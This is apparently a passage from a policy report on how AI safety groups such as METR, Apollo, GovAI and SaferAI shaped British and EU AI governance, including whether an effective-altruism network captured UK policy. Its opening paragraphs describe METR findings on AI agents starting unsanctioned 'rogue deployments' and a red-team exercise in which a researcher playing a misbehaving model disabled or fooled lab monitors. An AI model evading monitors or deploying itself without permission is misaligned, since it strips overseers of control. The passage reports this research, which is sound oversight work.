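METR, the testing group that worked with the British Taskforce under the name ARC Evals, has relied more on findings that nobody else could produce. For the report it published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission, but they couldn't have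 hidden a large one from an active investigation.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately. This finding is more useful to officials than a general warning because it identifies which safeguard failed and which would have worked.

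METR's effect on governments is harder to see. At least one government unit can use METR's evaluation software, but the progress report doesn't credit METR with changing any law or official guidance. Organisations with a unique finding seem more likely to be heard by policymakers than to change laws or guidance.

SaferAI got its role through a contract, as the risk-modelling partner in FAR.AI's consortium for the AI Office, so it will help the office decide when a model is too dangerous. GovAI is a subcontractor on the same project.

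| Group | Helped to draft EU rules | People in government roles | Government work | Findings from unusual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes, as a vice-chair of the Code | Yes, in Britain | EU subcontract | None known |
| METR | None known | Founder of its former parent body advised the British Taskforce | Partner of the British Taskforce | Yes, at four companies |
| SaferAI | None known | None known | EU contract | None known |
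| Apollo | As one of about 1,000 participants | One former researcher at the British institute | British contract, 2024 | Some, mainly at OpenAI |

Apollo has had several of these advantages in Britain but no known equivalent in the EU. If the OpenAI pilot produces findings that the AI Office can't get elsewhere, Apollo's position in Brussels could improve even if Apollo adds no governance staff.

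### Did a network of AI safety groups capture British policy?

In 2023 several critics argued that people close to effective altruism had too much say in Britain's AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. Keegan McBride, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that such views had found "strong support" with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his advisers. He expected the Bletchley summit to fail, partly because it focused on existential risk.

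Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) described personal and financial ties involving the Taskforce. Paul Christiano, a member of its advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism. He also ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners. The government didn't answer the investigators' questions about how it handled conflicts of interest.

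The article doesn't mention Apollo, but Apollo fits the pattern. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded Apollo too, and the Taskforce announced its work with Apollo on the day the article appeared. Coefficient Giving also funds GovAI.

Some of the ties in the article are to the technology industry. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's institute had received millions of dollars from Google. These ties might raise concerns about corporate influence, but they don't show that one movement was in charge. The article doesn't identify a decision that any of them changed.

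People who worried about extinction were dissatisfied with the official plans for the summit. In *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a 2023 post, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis complained that the plans never mentioned existential risk. The government's earlier policy paper had mentioned it once. The complaint is a fair but limited reply to McBride's claim about the summit's main purpose, since the organisers had chosen "loss of control risks" as one of their two main subjects.

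Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he wrote that the most pessimistic views dominated some of the discussions, "but by no means all". Meta's representatives argued strongly for optimism, and Martin placed himself between the two camps. He thought the summit was worthwhile but shared some of the critics' concern. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a catastrophic "Cyber 9/11" while paying too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind daily theft and disruption.

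In the United States, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, similarly accused Open Philanthropy of using its money to promote fear of AI. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise.

The critics had good evidence that the field was small, closely connected and poor at disclosing its interests, but much less evidence that it controlled British policy. Apollo and GovAI both wanted a regulator and didn't get one, and the institute later put more emphasis on crime and national security. The network probably had most influence at the start, when it helped make loss of control a normal subject for officials to discuss. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly book chapter, similarly links the movement's growth from a niche into the mainstream with its members' involvement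 in AI companies and policy debates.

A close network also makes it harder to isolate Apollo's own effect. Officials who hear the same advice from three groups may treat it as three independent opinions, even if the groups share a funder and read each other's drafts. Without Apollo, the Taskforce could still have heard about loss of control from Bengio, Christiano or ARC Evals, though it would probably have needed a different experiment to show at Bletchley.
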